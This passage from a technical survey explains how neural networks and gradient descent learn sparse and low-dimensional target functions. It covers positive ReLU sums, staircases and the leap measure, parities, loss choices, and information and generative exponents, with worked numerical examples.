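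*Learning Positive Linear Combinations of ReLUs in Fully Polynomial Time* (Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues, October 2026) gives an algorithm for networks whose output weights are all positive. Its running time is polynomial in d, k and 1/ε together. It works for Gaussian inputs and needs no assumption about how far apart the neurons' directions are. Without such assumptions, earlier algorithms took more than polynomial time in either k or 1/ε.

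The algorithm begins by subtracting the best linear function from the labels. What remains is a sum of terms β_i|⟨w_i, x⟩|/2, where β_i is the output weight and w_i is the direction of neuron i. The part of the labels of degree 2p + 2 then gives an estimate of the following matrix, for any vector u:

β₁⟨w₁, u⟩^(2p) w₁w₁ᵀ + … + β_k⟨w_k, u⟩^(2p) w_kw_kᵀ.

Suppose a random u is twice as strongly correlated with w₁ as with any other direction. With p = 10, the first term's weight relative to the others is about a million times what it would be with p = 0. The leading eigenvector of the matrix then points almost exactly along w₁, unless β₁ is extremely small. Repeating this with many random vectors gives a list containing a rough version of every important direction. The algorithm refines these directions step by step and discards the ones that don't match any neuron.

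Computing the matrix directly would take too many examples, because for a typical u the powers of ⟨w_i, u⟩ are tiny compared with the estimation errors. Diakonikolas and colleagues reduce these errors by using random vectors with complex entries. They report that they developed the ideas themselves over more than two years and used OpenAI's GPT models to check the proofs, simplify some statements and improve the presentation.

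The cancellation in the eight-neuron example can't happen here, because positive weights never cancel one another in the matrix above. The new algorithm also doesn't contradict the parity and lattice results. A positive sum of ReLUs is convex, so it can't have the repeated zigzags that those constructions use.

*Polynomial Learning of Positive ReLU Networks under Gaussian Inputs* (Zheng, 2026) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for the same networks that also allows arbitrary labels. With arbitrary labels, the error is at most the unavoidable noise, plus ε, plus a factor of order k³ (up to logarithms) times the squared distance from the best prediction to the nearest positive network. Because this factor is larger than 1, the guarantee is weaker than coming within ε of the best network, so it does not contradict the hardness result for a single ReLU.

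Diakonikolas and colleagues note that nobody knows whether a fully polynomial algorithm can learn, on Gaussian inputs, networks that have both positive and negative weights but no constants inside the neurons. Their own algorithm can run on correlational queries alone, so the lower bounds for correlational methods rule out extending it directly to such networks.

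## Which functions of a few coordinates does gradient descent learn efficiently?

When the inputs are random signs, linear methods need on the order of d³ examples to learn either the product z₁z₂z₃ of three unknown signs or the staircase z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃. For a two-layer network trained by stochastic gradient descent, the number of examples needed grows like d for the staircase and roughly like d² for the product, because training can find the staircase's coordinates one at a time but has to find the product's coordinates together.

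### How training finds the coordinates

In online stochastic gradient descent, each step uses a fresh example (x, y) and moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the squared error on it. Take one neuron aσ(⟨w, x⟩) with a smooth activation. On average, a step changes its weight on the input x_i in proportion to

a · average of (y − f(x)) σ′(⟨w, x⟩) x_i.

Early in training, the network's output f(x) is close to 0, and so are the weights. We can therefore drop f(x) and expand σ′(t) as σ′(0) + σ″(0)t + σ‴(0)t²/2 + …, with t = ⟨w, x⟩. The average of a product of signs is zero unless every sign appears an even number of times, so few terms survive. Let u₁, u₂ and u₃ be the neuron's weights on z₁, z₂ and z₃. For the staircase, they change at the following rates, to leading order:

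- u₁ at the rate aσ′(0), because of the term z₁
- u₂ at the rate aσ″(0)u₁, because of the term z₁z₂
- u₃ at the rate aσ‴(0)u₁u₂, because of the term z₁z₂z₃

If all three weights start at zero, only u₁ moves at first. Once u₁ is nonzero, u₂ starts to grow, and then u₃. After training time t, the three weights are proportional to t, t² and t⁴, regardless of the number of inputs. The weights on irrelevant inputs change only in proportion to their own size, which is about 1/√d, so they stay small. The neurons soon depend mainly on z₁, z₂ and z₃, and neurons with different output weights a have different values of u₁, u₂ and u₃. Finding good output weights is then a small least-squares problem, because three signs have only eight combinations.

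For the product z₁z₂z₃, the weights u₁, u₂ and u₃ change at rates aσ‴(0)u₂u₃, aσ‴(0)u₁u₃ and aσ‴(0)u₁u₂. If the weights start at zero, they never move. Random starting weights are about 1/√d in size, so the rates start at about 1/d. For a product of k signs, *SGD learning on neural networks* gives a signal of d^(−(k−1)/2) for the relevant inputs and d^(−(k+1)/2) for the others.

We can roughly estimate the number of examples needed from these rates. With step size η, the randomness of single examples moves each weight by about η√T over T steps, while the signal moves the relevant weights by about ηT/d. The movement from the signal has to exceed the starting size 1/√d before the movement from the noise does. This requires ηT/d ≥ 1/√d and η√T ≤ 1/√d, which together give T ≥ d², or a million examples for d = 1000. The same calculation gives d^(k−1) for a product of k signs. For the staircase,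 the signal has constant size, so d examples are enough, up to constants.

Abbe and colleagues simulated training on both targets, with 300 inputs and 300 neurons. On the staircase, the network learned the three terms in order of degree.

### The merged-staircase property

Any function h of P signs is a weighted sum of products of those signs, called its *Fourier expansion*. The coefficient of each product is the average, over all sign inputs, of h times that product. For example, the function that equals 1 if z₁ and z₂ are both 1, and −1 otherwise, is (z₁ + z₂ + z₁z₂ − 1)/2.

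A function has the *merged-staircase property* if we can order the products in its expansion so that each one contains at most one sign that doesn't appear in the earlier products. The function z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₂z₃ + z₃z₄ has it, although its terms aren't nested, and so does z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₄ + z₁z₂z₃z₄. The functions z₁z₂z₃, z₁ + z₁z₂z₃ and z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₃z₄ don't have it.

Abbe and colleagues relate this property to learning in the *mean-field regime*, where the network's output is the average of N neurons, the step size is small, and the number of steps times the step size stays bounded as d grows. The distribution of neurons then closely follows a continuous flow, as in the work of Chizat and Bach. Abbe and colleagues ask whether a number of examples proportional to d, each used once, is enough to reach any given error.

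When the target depends on only P inputs, Abbe and colleagues simplify the flow. The many irrelevant signs together add a term to ⟨w, x⟩ that behaves like a Gaussian variable, so P + 2 numbers describe each neuron: its output weight, its P relevant weights, and the length of the rest of its weight vector. The relevant weights start at about 1/√d, which goes to zero as d grows. The target is learnable in this regime exactly when the simplified flow, started with all relevant weights at zero, can bring the error arbitrarily close to zero.

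This makes the property necessary. When the target is z₁ + z₁z₂z₃, for example, the weight u₁ grows, but u₂ and u₃ stay equal because the target is symmetric in z₂ and z₃. Their rate of change is then proportional to their value, which starts at zero, so they stay at zero and the network never learns the term z₁z₂z₃. Every function without the property has at least one input whose weight stays at zero in the same way.

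The property is only nearly sufficient, because symmetry can prevent learning even when the property holds. For example, the function z₁ + z₂ + z₁z₃ + z₂z₄ stays the same if we swap z₁ with z₂ and z₃ with z₄ together. In the simplified flow, every neuron therefore has u₁ = u₂ and u₃ = u₄. The network must then give z₁z₃, z₁z₄, z₂z₃ and z₂z₄ the same coefficient c, but the target's coefficients are 1, 0, 0 and 1. The error is at least 2(1 − c)² + 2c², which is never below 1, a quarter of the target's squared norm. In simulations by Abbe and colleagues, training also got stuck on z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₁z₂z₃.

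If we fix which products appear and draw their coefficients at random from a continuous distribution, the probability of getting one of these exceptions is zero. Abbe and colleagues prove that the network learns all other functions with the property. They train the inner weights first and then the output weights, using the activation (1 + t)^L with L = 2^(8P), a polynomial of degree 16,777,216 for P = 3. They extend the result to other activations under a technical condition. Plain staircases such as z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ have no such symmetry, and many smooth activations work for them with any non-zero coefficients. The relevant derivatives of the activation at 0 must be non-zero, as the rates above suggest.

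A linear method needs about d^P examples to learn a staircase with P terms accurately. If P grows with d, however slowly, this number eventually exceeds every fixed power of d, while the network still needs only a polynomial number if P grows slowly enough. But the proof's bound for the network contains the factor e^(e^P), which is already about 5 × 10²³ for P = 4, so the proof establishes this gap only in the limit of very large d.

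### Larger leaps

The *leap* of a function measures how far it is from having the merged-staircase property. It is the largest number of new signs that any product adds to those before it, when the products are ordered to make that number as small as possible. Functions with the merged-staircase property have leap 1, and a single product of k signs has leap k. The function z₁ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₂z₃z₄z₅z₆z₇ has leap 4 because its last product adds four new signs.

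*SGD learning on neural networks* conjectures that online stochastic gradient descent with the squared loss needs about d^max(leap − 1, 1) steps, apart from the rare exceptions. The conjecture covers fully connected networks whose starting weights have no preferred direction. Each step takes about d operations per neuron, so the training time is about d^max(leap, 2). The table shows these estimates for d = 1000, leaving out constants and logarithms.

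| Target | Leap | Examples, linear method | Examples, network | Training time, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ | 1 | 10⁹ | 10³ | 10⁶ |
| z₁z₂z₃ | 3 | 10⁹ | 10⁶ | 10⁹ |
| z₁z₂z₃z₄z₅z₆ | 6 | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁸ |
| z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄z₅z₆ | 3 | 10¹⁸ | 10⁶ | 10⁹ |

When the target is a single product, the network needs only a factor of d fewer examples than a linear method. The reduction is much larger when the target also contains intermediate terms. Adding z₁z₂z₃ to the six-sign product divides the number of examples the network needs by a billion, because training finds the first three signs and then has only three more to find.

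An experiment with d = 100 and 300 neurons shows the same pattern. The target was a sum of four nested products, of 1, 5, 9 and 14 signs, so the leaps were 1, 4, 4 and 5. The test error plateaued and then dropped once for each product. The plateaus lasted roughly d, d³, d³ and d⁴ steps, as the conjecture predicts. There are about 4 × 10¹⁶ products of 14 signs out of 100, so a linear method could not feasibly learn the last term.

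The conjecture has been proved only for Gaussian inputs and a restricted class of targets. Gaussian inputs allow higher powers of a coordinate to appear, so the leap counts each new coordinate as many times as its degree. The targets are sums of nested products in which each product raises the degree by at least two, and they depend on a few coordinates, not on arbitrary directions. The training procedure differs from common practice because it trains the inner weights before the output weights and uses a projection step to keep the inner weights from growing too large. Under these conditions, the network finds the relevant coordinates in about d^(leap − 1) steps. The proof that the output weights then fit the target covers only some of these functions.

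When the inputs are random signs, correlational query algorithms need on the order of d^leap queries, which matches the conjectured training time. For Gaussian inputs, where the training result holds, the proved lower bound is only d^(leap/2). Neither bound strictly covers online gradient descent, because it uses one example at a time instead of making queries.

The number of relevant signs also has to stay fixed as d grows. Suppose the target has a linear term for each of P signs plus the product of half of them. The leap is 1, and training finds the P signs quickly, but the network must still learn a product of P/2 known signs, which can be hard when P is large.

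### Training on parities

Parities are the worst case under this measure because they have no intermediate terms. Barak and colleagues trained 15 network designs on them, including two-layer ReLU networks with 10 to 1,000 neurons and single neurons with an oscillating activation. The parities were products of 2, 3 or 4 signs, and the networks had 10, 20 or 30 inputs. Training used fresh examples at every step, in batches of 1 to 1,024, with three loss functions and three kinds of random starting weights.

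In every combination, at least one of four learning rates brought at least 5 of 25 runs to 100 percent accuracy within 100,000 steps. The number of steps grew like a power of d, with an exponent proportional to k, but the exponent became worse on larger problems. There are only 27,405 products of four signs out of 30, so a program that tests them all would also finish quickly. The experiments show that ordinary training gets near the query lower bound on small problems, but they don't show that it beats a search.

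The error typically stayed at the level of guessing for most of training and then fell suddenly. Barak and colleagues give evidence that this was not a random search eventually getting lucky. A random search is most likely to succeed on its first tries, but none of a million training runs succeeded much earlier than usual. Runs that started from the same weights but used different examples took similar times to succeed. The largest change in any weight since the start also grew steadily while the error stayed flat.

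They attribute the steady progress to a small difference in the gradient between relevant and irrelevant inputs. A ReLU isn't smooth at 0, so the Taylor expansion above doesn't apply, but a similar difference exists. If all the weights of a ReLU neuron start at 1, the neuron is active exactly when at least half of the signs are +1. The average gradient for each input is then a Fourier coefficient of this majority function. This coefficient has degree k − 1 for the relevant inputs and degree k + 1 for the others, where it is smaller. The difference is about d^(−(k−1)/2), so about d^(k−1) examples are enough to find the hidden set.

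Barak and colleagues' theorem for ReLU networks uses about d steps with batches of about d^k examples, for a total of about d^(k+1) examples. It also needs specially chosen starting signs. For a simplified network that multiplies k linear functions, they prove that gradient flow spends almost all of its training time with an error of at least 49 percent.

In *Pareto Frontiers in Deep Feature Learning* (2023), Edelman, Goel and colleagues studied training that reuses a fixed data set many times. They made about 200,000 training runs, mainly on products of three or four signs out of 100, with 10 to 100,000 neurons and 100 to a million examples. Wide networks learned from far fewer than d^k examples. Widening the network raised the chance of success and lowered the number of steps and examples needed, although bounds based on the size of a network class would predict that wider networks overfit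 more.

They explain this with neurons that start in a good position by chance. Suppose each neuron starts with only s non-zero weights. If these include the weights on all k relevant inputs, the neuron needs about s^(k−1) examples to identify those inputs, instead of d^(k−1). For d = 100, k = 3 and s = 10, this is roughly 100 examples instead of 10,000. Only about one neuron in 1,350 starts this way, so the network has to be wide. Their theorem makes this trade-off between width and examples precise for even k and s well above k, with a width of order (d/s)^k. Its bound on the number of examples has an extra factor of about d², which they say a modified training step would remove.

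A lower bound limits how far weights, steps and examples can be traded against one another. Learning every product of k signs with probability δ requires the number of weights times the number of steps times the number of examples to exceed about δ/2 times the number of possible products. The bound assumes small worst-case errors in the gradients.

In the experiments, networks of moderate width sometimes did worse with more data, but this effect disappeared in wider networks. Starting each neuron with two non-zero weights worked best in smaller tests. Edelman and colleagues then tried wide networks with sparse starting weights on 16 standard tabular classification tasks, where tree-based methods often beat neural networks. Their networks did better than tuned random forests on some of the tasks.

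In *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-sparse Parity Problems*, Kou, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove that a network can learn a parity, a product of k signs, from about d^(k−1) examples. Training takes about k log d steps, and the number of neurons depends only on k. Each example yields one gradient entry per weight, so the total number of queries is about d^k, which matches the lower bound. For d = 1000 and k = 4, the network needs about a billion examples, compared with 10¹⁵ in the theorem of Barak and colleagues. For k = 2, Glasgow had already shown that a ReLU network can learn from about d examples.

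Kou and colleagues use the activation z^k, which simplifies the calculation. For a relevant input, the average gradient is ±k! times the product of the neuron's weights on the other relevant inputs. For an irrelevant input it is zero, because the derivative kz^(k−1) has too low a degree to cancel the remaining signs. If the weights start at ±1, ⟨w, x⟩ is about √d in size, so the gradient from a single example is about k·d^((k−1)/2) in size. Averaging over a batch of about d^(k−1) examples reduces this noise to a constant well below k!.

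Each training step then replaces every gradient entry by its sign, or by 0 if it is smaller than k!/10, and shrinks all weights by a fixed fraction. The weights on irrelevant inputs shrink towards zero. In about half of the neurons, the signs of the starting weights match the sign of the output weight, and the relevant weights in these neurons stay at ±1. The activation is z^k, so the procedure requires knowing k, which makes it closer to an algorithm built for parities than to ordinary training.

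### Changing the loss function

The leap in its original form describes training with the squared loss, in which the label enters the gradient only as a factor. Joshi, Misiakiewicz and Srebro (2024), in *On the Complexity of Learning Sparse Functions with Statistical and Gradient Queries*, show that other losses can make some functions much easier to learn. Their example is

y = z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₄ + z₁z₃z₄ + z₂z₃z₄.

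Its leap is 3, so the squared loss requires on the order of d³ queries. With the absolute loss |y − f(x)|, about d are enough. The label depends only on how many of the four signs are −1:

| Number of −1s | Sign patterns | Label y | Average of z₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | −2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | −1/2 |
| 4 | 1 | −4 | −1 |

The average of y·z₁ over all 16 patterns is (4 − 4 − 4 + 4)/16 = 0, so the squared loss has no signal for z₁ at the start. The gradient of the absolute loss contains the sign of y − f(x) instead of its value. While f(x) is near 0, the signal for z₁ therefore depends on the average of sign(y)·z₁, which is (1 − 2 − 2 + 1)/16 = −1/8. Each of the four relevant inputs has a signal that doesn't shrink with d.

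Joshi and colleagues define a leap for each loss function. A product of signs counts as detectable if it correlates with some function of the label that the loss's gradient can produce. For the absolute loss, the leap is always as small as for an algorithm that can use the labels in any way. For some functions of P signs, the leap is 1 with the absolute loss and P − 1 with the squared loss. They prove that, again with rare exceptions, online gradient descent on a two-layer network in the mean-field regime learns functions of leap 1 in about d steps and gets stuck for longer than that on functions of larger leap.

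For labels with only two values, changing the loss doesn't lower the leap, so parities are equally hard with any loss.

The same paper measures how much an algorithm gains from using earlier answers to choose later queries. To learn the four-term staircase with the squared loss, an algorithm needs only about d queries if each can depend on the answers so far, but about d⁴ if it has to fix them all in advance. Training with many gradient steps corresponds roughly to choosing queries as answers arrive, and training with one large step to fixing them in advance.

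### Other input distributions

All these results assume independent, evenly distributed inputs. According to *Learning Juntas under Markov Random Fields*, it is still a major open problem to find an algorithm that, for such inputs, learns every function of k coordinates with a running-time exponent that grows more slowly than k. Blum and Langley posed the general problem in 1994.

Less regular inputs can make learning harder. *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (2026) uses Valiant's general model, where the learner must handle any input distribution. It shows that if learning with errors is as hard as cryptographers assume, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn all functions of k coordinates, even when k grows more slowly than log d.

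Parities are easy to learn under some other input distributions. If each sign is independently +1 with probability 3/4, its average is 1/2. For a product y of three signs, the average of y·x_i is 1/4 if x_i is one of the three and 1/16 if it isn't. This difference doesn't shrink as d grows, so the gradient distinguishes the relevant inputs from the others from the start. Earlier work used shifted distributions like this to train networks on parities, and a 2025 paper extended the idea to general functions of k coordinates.

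In *The Benefits of Temporal Correlations*, Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel (2026) keep each input uniformly distributed but drop independence between examples. The inputs follow a random walk that, at each step, flips one randomly chosen sign with probability 1/2 and otherwise changes nothing. If the label changes, it must depend on the flipped sign. With d = 1000, each sign flips about once in 2,000 steps, so a program that records which flips change the label finds the ten signs of a hidden product in about 6,000 steps on average.

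Researchers have long known that such special-purpose programs work. Cornacchia and colleagues prove that a two-layer ReLU network can do something similar when its loss compares the change in the label between consecutive examples with the change in the network's output. In the first phase, all inner weights start at zero, and the gradient for input j is a sum of terms proportional to (change in y)·(change in x_j). For an irrelevant input, every term is zero, because a step that flips x_j leaves the label unchanged, and a step that changes the label flips a different input. For a relevant input, the positive and negative terms cancel on average, but their sum over a finite batch is almost never exactly zero. A large enough step size therefore gives sizeable weights to the relevant inputs only. In the second phase, training fits the output weights with the ordinary squared loss.

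For fixed k, the number of examples grows only linearly in d, up to logarithmic factors, but the other factors are large. The bound for the second phase contains 1/ε¹⁸, where the probability of failure is of order ε, so it is far too large to use even if we allow a failure rate of a few percent.

The gain from the random walk depends on the loss. Cornacchia and colleagues prove that noisy gradient descent with large batches and a standard convex loss, computed on each example separately, faces nearly the same barrier on the random walk as on independent inputs. The proof doesn't cover small batches, and in their experiments small-batch training with the squared loss sometimes benefited from the walk.

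## How many samples do efficient algorithms need for functions of a few directions?

With random signs as inputs, gradient descent has to find a few of the d coordinates, but with Gaussian inputs the target may depend on an arbitrary direction. Let each input x be a list of d independent standard Gaussian numbers, and let the label be y = g(t) plus noise, where t = ⟨u, x⟩ and u is an unknown unit vector. For almost any g, exhaustive search over a fine grid of directions finds u from about d examples. Efficient algorithms may need a much higher power of d, and two whole numbers computed from g predict that power.

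### The information exponent and the generative exponent

The definitions of both numbers use the *Hermite polynomials* He₁, He₂, He₃ and so on. The first four are t, t² − 1, t³ − 3t and t⁴ − 6t² + 3. If t is a standard Gaussian variable, the average of He_j(t)He_k(t) is zero for j ≠ k and k! for j = k, so the polynomials act like perpendicular axes for functions of t.

The *information exponent* q is the lowest degree k ≥ 1 at which the average of y·He_k(t) is non-zero. It is 1 for the ReLU, 2 for |t| and t², and 3 for t³ − 3t. *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues, 2024) introduced the *generative exponent* s, the lowest degree k ≥ 1 at which the average of T(y)·He_k(t) is non-zero for some function T of the label. Equivalently, s is the lowest degree at which knowing the label changes the expected value of He_k(t). Since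 T(y) = y is allowed, s is never larger than q.

For y = t³ − 3t without noise, the average of y·t is 3 − 3 = 0, but the average of y³·t is 324, so s = 1 and the direction u is easy to find. The label exceeds 2 only if t exceeds 2, and it is below −2 only if t is below −2. About 4.6 percent of examples have such labels. If we average their inputs, flipping the sign of those with negative labels, we get about 2.37u plus noise. For d = 1000, the cosine of the angle between this average and u is about 0.45 with 1,000 examples in total and 0.85 with 10,000, compared with about 0.03 for a random direction. Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues show that s is at most 2 for every polynomial and equals 2 only for even ones.

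The function g(t) = t²e^(−t²) is much harder. Let v = t², so that y = ve^(−v). As v increases, y rises until v = 1 and then falls, so almost every label has two possible values of v, one on each side of 1. If the label is 0.3, v is 0.489 with probability 0.605 and 1.781 with probability 0.395, so its average is 1. The average is 1 for every label, the same as before we see the label, so no transformation of the label correlates with t² − 1. Odd degrees carry no information because g is even. The average of t⁴ does depend on the label, so q = s = 4.

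### Why one-pass gradient descent needs d^(q−1) examples

For a single neuron g(⟨w, x⟩) that already uses the right function g, let α = ⟨w, u⟩ be the cosine between its weight vector w and the hidden direction u. At a random start, α is about 1/√d. Each step of one-pass (online) gradient descent moves w by ηv, where η is a small step size and v is a gradient perpendicular to w, and then rescales w to length 1. *Smoothing the Landscape Boosts the Signal for SGD* (Damian, Nichani and colleagues, 2023) estimates the number of steps by comparing the signal in v with its noise.

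The signal comes from the average of y·g(⟨w, x⟩), which training tries to increase. If c_k is the average of g(t)He_k(t), this average equals

c₀² + c₁²α + c₂²α²/2! + c₃²α³/3! + …

The first non-zero term after c₀² has degree q, and it dominates while α is small. Its derivative is proportional to α^(q−1), so a step raises α by about ηα^(q−1) on average.

The noise comes from the other directions. The gradient has d coordinates of roughly constant size, so its squared length is about d. The step lengthens w by adding a random component of length η√d, and rescaling w then shrinks α by a factor of about 1 − η²d/2. The expected change in α is therefore about

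ηα^(q−1) − η²dα/2.

The best step size is η = α^(q−2)/d, which increases α by α^(2q−3)/(2d) per step. Doubling α then takes about 2dα^(4−2q) steps, or 2d^(q−1) from the starting value α = 1/√d.

For q = 3 and d = 1000, the first doubling of the neuron's correlation with u takes on the order of a million examples. The next doubling takes a quarter as many, so training uses nearly all its data before the correlation is noticeable. For q = 2, each doubling takes about d steps and there are about log d doublings, so the total is about d log d.

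Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020) proved these rates in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*. On the order of d examples suffice for q = 1, d log d for q = 2 and d^(q−1) for q ≥ 3, up to logarithmic factors. With far fewer, α stays near zero for the whole run. This lower bound assumes small steps and weights rescaled to length 1. According to *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026), the information exponent also determines the number of steps for standard one-pass training, again about d^(q−1).

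The rates help explain why Ghorbani and colleagues had difficulty training networks on φ₂, for which q is at least 5. With 500 inputs, one-pass gradient descent would need about 500⁴ examples, or 60 billion, but they used 250,000.

### Averaging the gradient over many directions

The lower bound for correlational query algorithms is d^(q/2) examples, well below the d^(q−1) that one-pass gradient descent needs. Two random directions have a cosine of about 1/√d, so two targets with different hidden directions have a correlation of only about d^(−q/2). An algorithm that relies on such correlations needs about d^(q/2) examples to detect them. For q = 3 and d = 1000, the bound is about 32,000 examples, compared with a million for one-pass gradient descent.

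Damian, Nichani and colleagues closed this gap by *smoothing* the loss. At each step they average the loss over many random perturbations of w, each λ times as long as w. Smoothing reduces the number of examples needed to about d^(q−1)/λ^(2q−4), and λ can be as large as d^(1/4), which gives d^(q/2). For d = 1000, this largest perturbation is 5.6 times as long as w, so the perturbed vectors are mostly noise.

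To see why this helps, we can average over all directions. For y = t³ − 3t, the gradient on one example is proportional to y(⟨w, x⟩² − 1)x. The average of ⟨w, x⟩² over all w of length 1 is ‖x‖²/d, so the averaged gradient is

y(‖x‖²/d − 1)x.

Its mean is (6/d)u, about the same size as the signal at a single random w. But the noise in one example now has a length of about 3.5, compared with about 110 for a single w when d = 1000. The noise is smaller because ‖x‖²/d − 1 is typically close to zero, while ⟨w, x⟩² − 1 isn't.

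With 32,000 examples, the average of these vectors has a cosine of about 0.3 with u. We can then replace w by the average of y(⟨w, x⟩² − 1)x over a fresh batch of the same size, rescaled to length 1. Three such rounds raise the cosine to about 0.5, then 0.7, then 0.8. The whole procedure uses about 130,000 examples.

Averaging w over time can replace explicit smoothing. In *Improved high-dimensional estimation with Langevin dynamics and stochastic weight averaging*, Wei, Damian and Lee (2026) let w move randomly over the sphere while the gradient on a fixed data set pulls it very weakly. At any moment, w is almost uncorrelated with u. But over a long time the random movements average out and leave the effect of the pull, so the average position of w points along the gradient averaged over the sphere.

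When q is odd, this takes about d^((q+1)/2) examples, or d^(q/2) if ordinary one-pass training continues from the average. When q is even, the average pull is zero by symmetry, so Wei and colleagues average the matrix wwᵀ and take its leading eigenvector, which needs d^(q/2) examples. The bound on the running time is large, more than d³ for q = 3. They conjecture that gradient descent on small batches reaches the same rate without added noise, because its gradients are already noisy.

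### Using the same examples twice

Smoothing can't beat d^(q/2), because the label still enters every average as a plain factor y. Taking two gradient steps on the same example removes this limit, even with the squared loss. Suppose a neuron σ(⟨w, x⟩) starts at w = 0 and σ′(t) = 1 + t². With step size c/d, and ignoring constant factors, the first step on the example (x, y) gives w = (c/d)yx. The neuron's input on the same example is now

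⟨w, x⟩ = cy‖x‖²/d ≈ cy,

because ‖x‖² is close to d. The second gradient is therefore proportional to

yσ′(cy)x = (y + c²y³)x.

For y = t³ − 3t, the first term averages to zero and the second to 324c²u. Training has cubed the label by itself, which doesn't happen with a fresh second example x′, because ⟨x, x′⟩ is only about √d and the neuron's input is therefore close to zero. The correlational lower bound doesn't apply when examples are reused, because w then depends on the label of the example used to compute the gradient.

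Dandi, Troiani and others had made this observation for particular functions. *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (Lee, Oko and colleagues, 2024) turned it into a guarantee for all polynomials g. For every polynomial, some power of the label has an information exponent of at most 2, or 1 if the polynomial isn't even. Two gradient steps on each batch produce this power, so a two-layer network learns the target from about d examples, up to logarithmic factors, with a constant that grows exponentially with the degree. For other functions, the network needs about d^(s−1) examples when s is at least 2. The result disproves a conjecture from *SGD learning on neural networks* that gradient descent on a fixed data set with the squared loss can't do better than d^(q/2) examples.

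The algorithm in the proof differs from common practice. Each neuron has its own random polynomial activation, the inner weights train before the output weights, and after every two steps the weights move only part of the way to their new values.

Lee and colleagues ran an experiment with more ordinary training, using a ReLU network with 1,024 neurons and the target t³ − 3t. When trained for 16,384 steps on one fixed batch, the network reached a low test error with a number of examples roughly proportional to d. One-pass training with batches of eight hadn't found the direction even after more than d² examples. Reusing data also helps when q = 2. *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* (2026) shows that full-batch training needs fewer examples than one-pass training on a quadratic target, for which one-pass training needs about d log d.

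### The limit for transformed labels

If the algorithm can apply any transformation to the labels, the limit depends on s instead of q. Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues prove that statistical query algorithms and low-degree polynomials need about d^(s/2) examples. They also give an efficient method that needs no more examples than this when s is at least 2. The method replaces each label with the expected value of He_s(t) given that label, then averages over directions as above.

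For s = 4, the second step takes the leading eigenvector of the average of

T(y)(‖x‖² − d − 4)xxᵀ,

where T(y) is the transformed label. They tested this on t²e^(−t²) with d = 4096, and the eigenvector began to correlate with u at about the multiple of d² that their theory predicts. For every whole number s, they also construct a smooth, bounded function with that generative exponent. The gap between d^(s/2) and the d examples that exhaustive search needs can therefore be any power of d.

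Both examples of averaging over directions use the length of x. If we rescale all inputs to length 1, as people often do before training, we lose this information. *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs in Learning Multi-Index Models via Harmonic Analysis*, by Latourelle-Vigeant and Misiakiewicz, reports that the number of examples then stays at d^(s/2), but the running time of the best algorithms rises from about d^(s/2+1) to about d^s.

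Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?*, reach the limit by training a two-layer network with gradients. At each step, they average the gradients over many randomly perturbed copies of each neuron's weights, which has the same effect as smoothing. They transform the labels by changing the loss function, as Joshi and colleagues did for random signs. The activation contains no Hermite polynomials of degree below s, because those would add noise but no signal. For every s, about d^(s/2) examples are enough (or d if s = 1), up to logarithms. In their experiments on t²e^(−t²), the number of examples needed grew roughly like d², as the theorem predicts.

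The following table gives the orders of magnitude for d = 1000, without constants or logarithms.

| Method | t³ − 3t (q = 3, s = 1) | t²e^(−t²) (q = 4, s = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Rotation-invariant kernel | 10⁹ | no fixed power of d is enough |
| One-pass gradient descent | 10⁶ | 10⁹ |
| Gradient descent on a smoothed loss | 32,000 | 10⁶ |
| Gradient descent with reused batches | 1,000 | 10⁹ |
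| Transformed labels and averaging over directions | 1,000 | 10⁶ |

Chen and colleagues show that about k^s examples are enough when u has only k non-zero entries and k is much smaller than √d. They also prove that statistical query algorithms need about as many. For d = 1000, k = 10 and s = 4, this is 10,000 examples instead of a million. Random perturbations of the weights rarely overlap with the k relevant inputs, so the algorithm assigns each of d neurons its own input and includes that input in all of the neuron's perturbations. At least k neurons then overlap with u. The algorithm keeps the k largest entries of each neuron's averaged gradient and copies the strongest result to all neurons.

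Their method is still far from ordinary training. The user has to know s to choose the activation and the loss. The output weights stay fixed at a tiny common value while the inner weights train, and each step uses fresh data and fresh perturbations. The theorem uses about d^((s+1)/2) perturbed copies of each neuron, or about 32 million for d = 1000 and s = 4. They expect that a wide enough network with random starting weights wouldn't need new perturbations at every step, but they haven't proved it.

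Functions with s above 2 are also sensitive to small changes. If we change t²e^(−t²) to t²e^(−1.1t²), the correlation with t² − 1 is no longer zero, and q falls from 4 to 2. This correlation is weak, so finding u from the average of yxxᵀ takes on the order of 100d examples. For d = 1000 this is 100,000, a tenth of d².

### Several hidden directions

If the label depends on several directions, an algorithm can use the ones it has already found to look for the rest, as in the staircases on random signs. Latourelle-Vigeant and Misiakiewicz illustrate this with

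y = z₁ + z₁z₂z₃,

where z_i is the sign of ⟨w_i, x⟩ and w₁, w₂ and w₃ are perpendicular unknown directions. Fitting all three directions at once from the cubic term takes about d^(3/2) examples. In two steps, about d are enough. The average of yx is about 0.8w₁, which gives the first direction. Multiplying the label by z₁ then leaves 1 + z₂z₃, and the average of (yz₁ − 1)xxᵀ is (2/π)(w₂w₃ᵀ + w₃w₂ᵀ). Its two eigenvectors with non-zero eigenvalues span the plane of w₂ and w₃. For d = 1000, this reduces the number of examples from about 32,000 to about 1,000, ignoring constants. An algorithm that transforms the labels has another way to find w₂ and w₃ with about d examples, because y² = 2 + 2z₂z₃.

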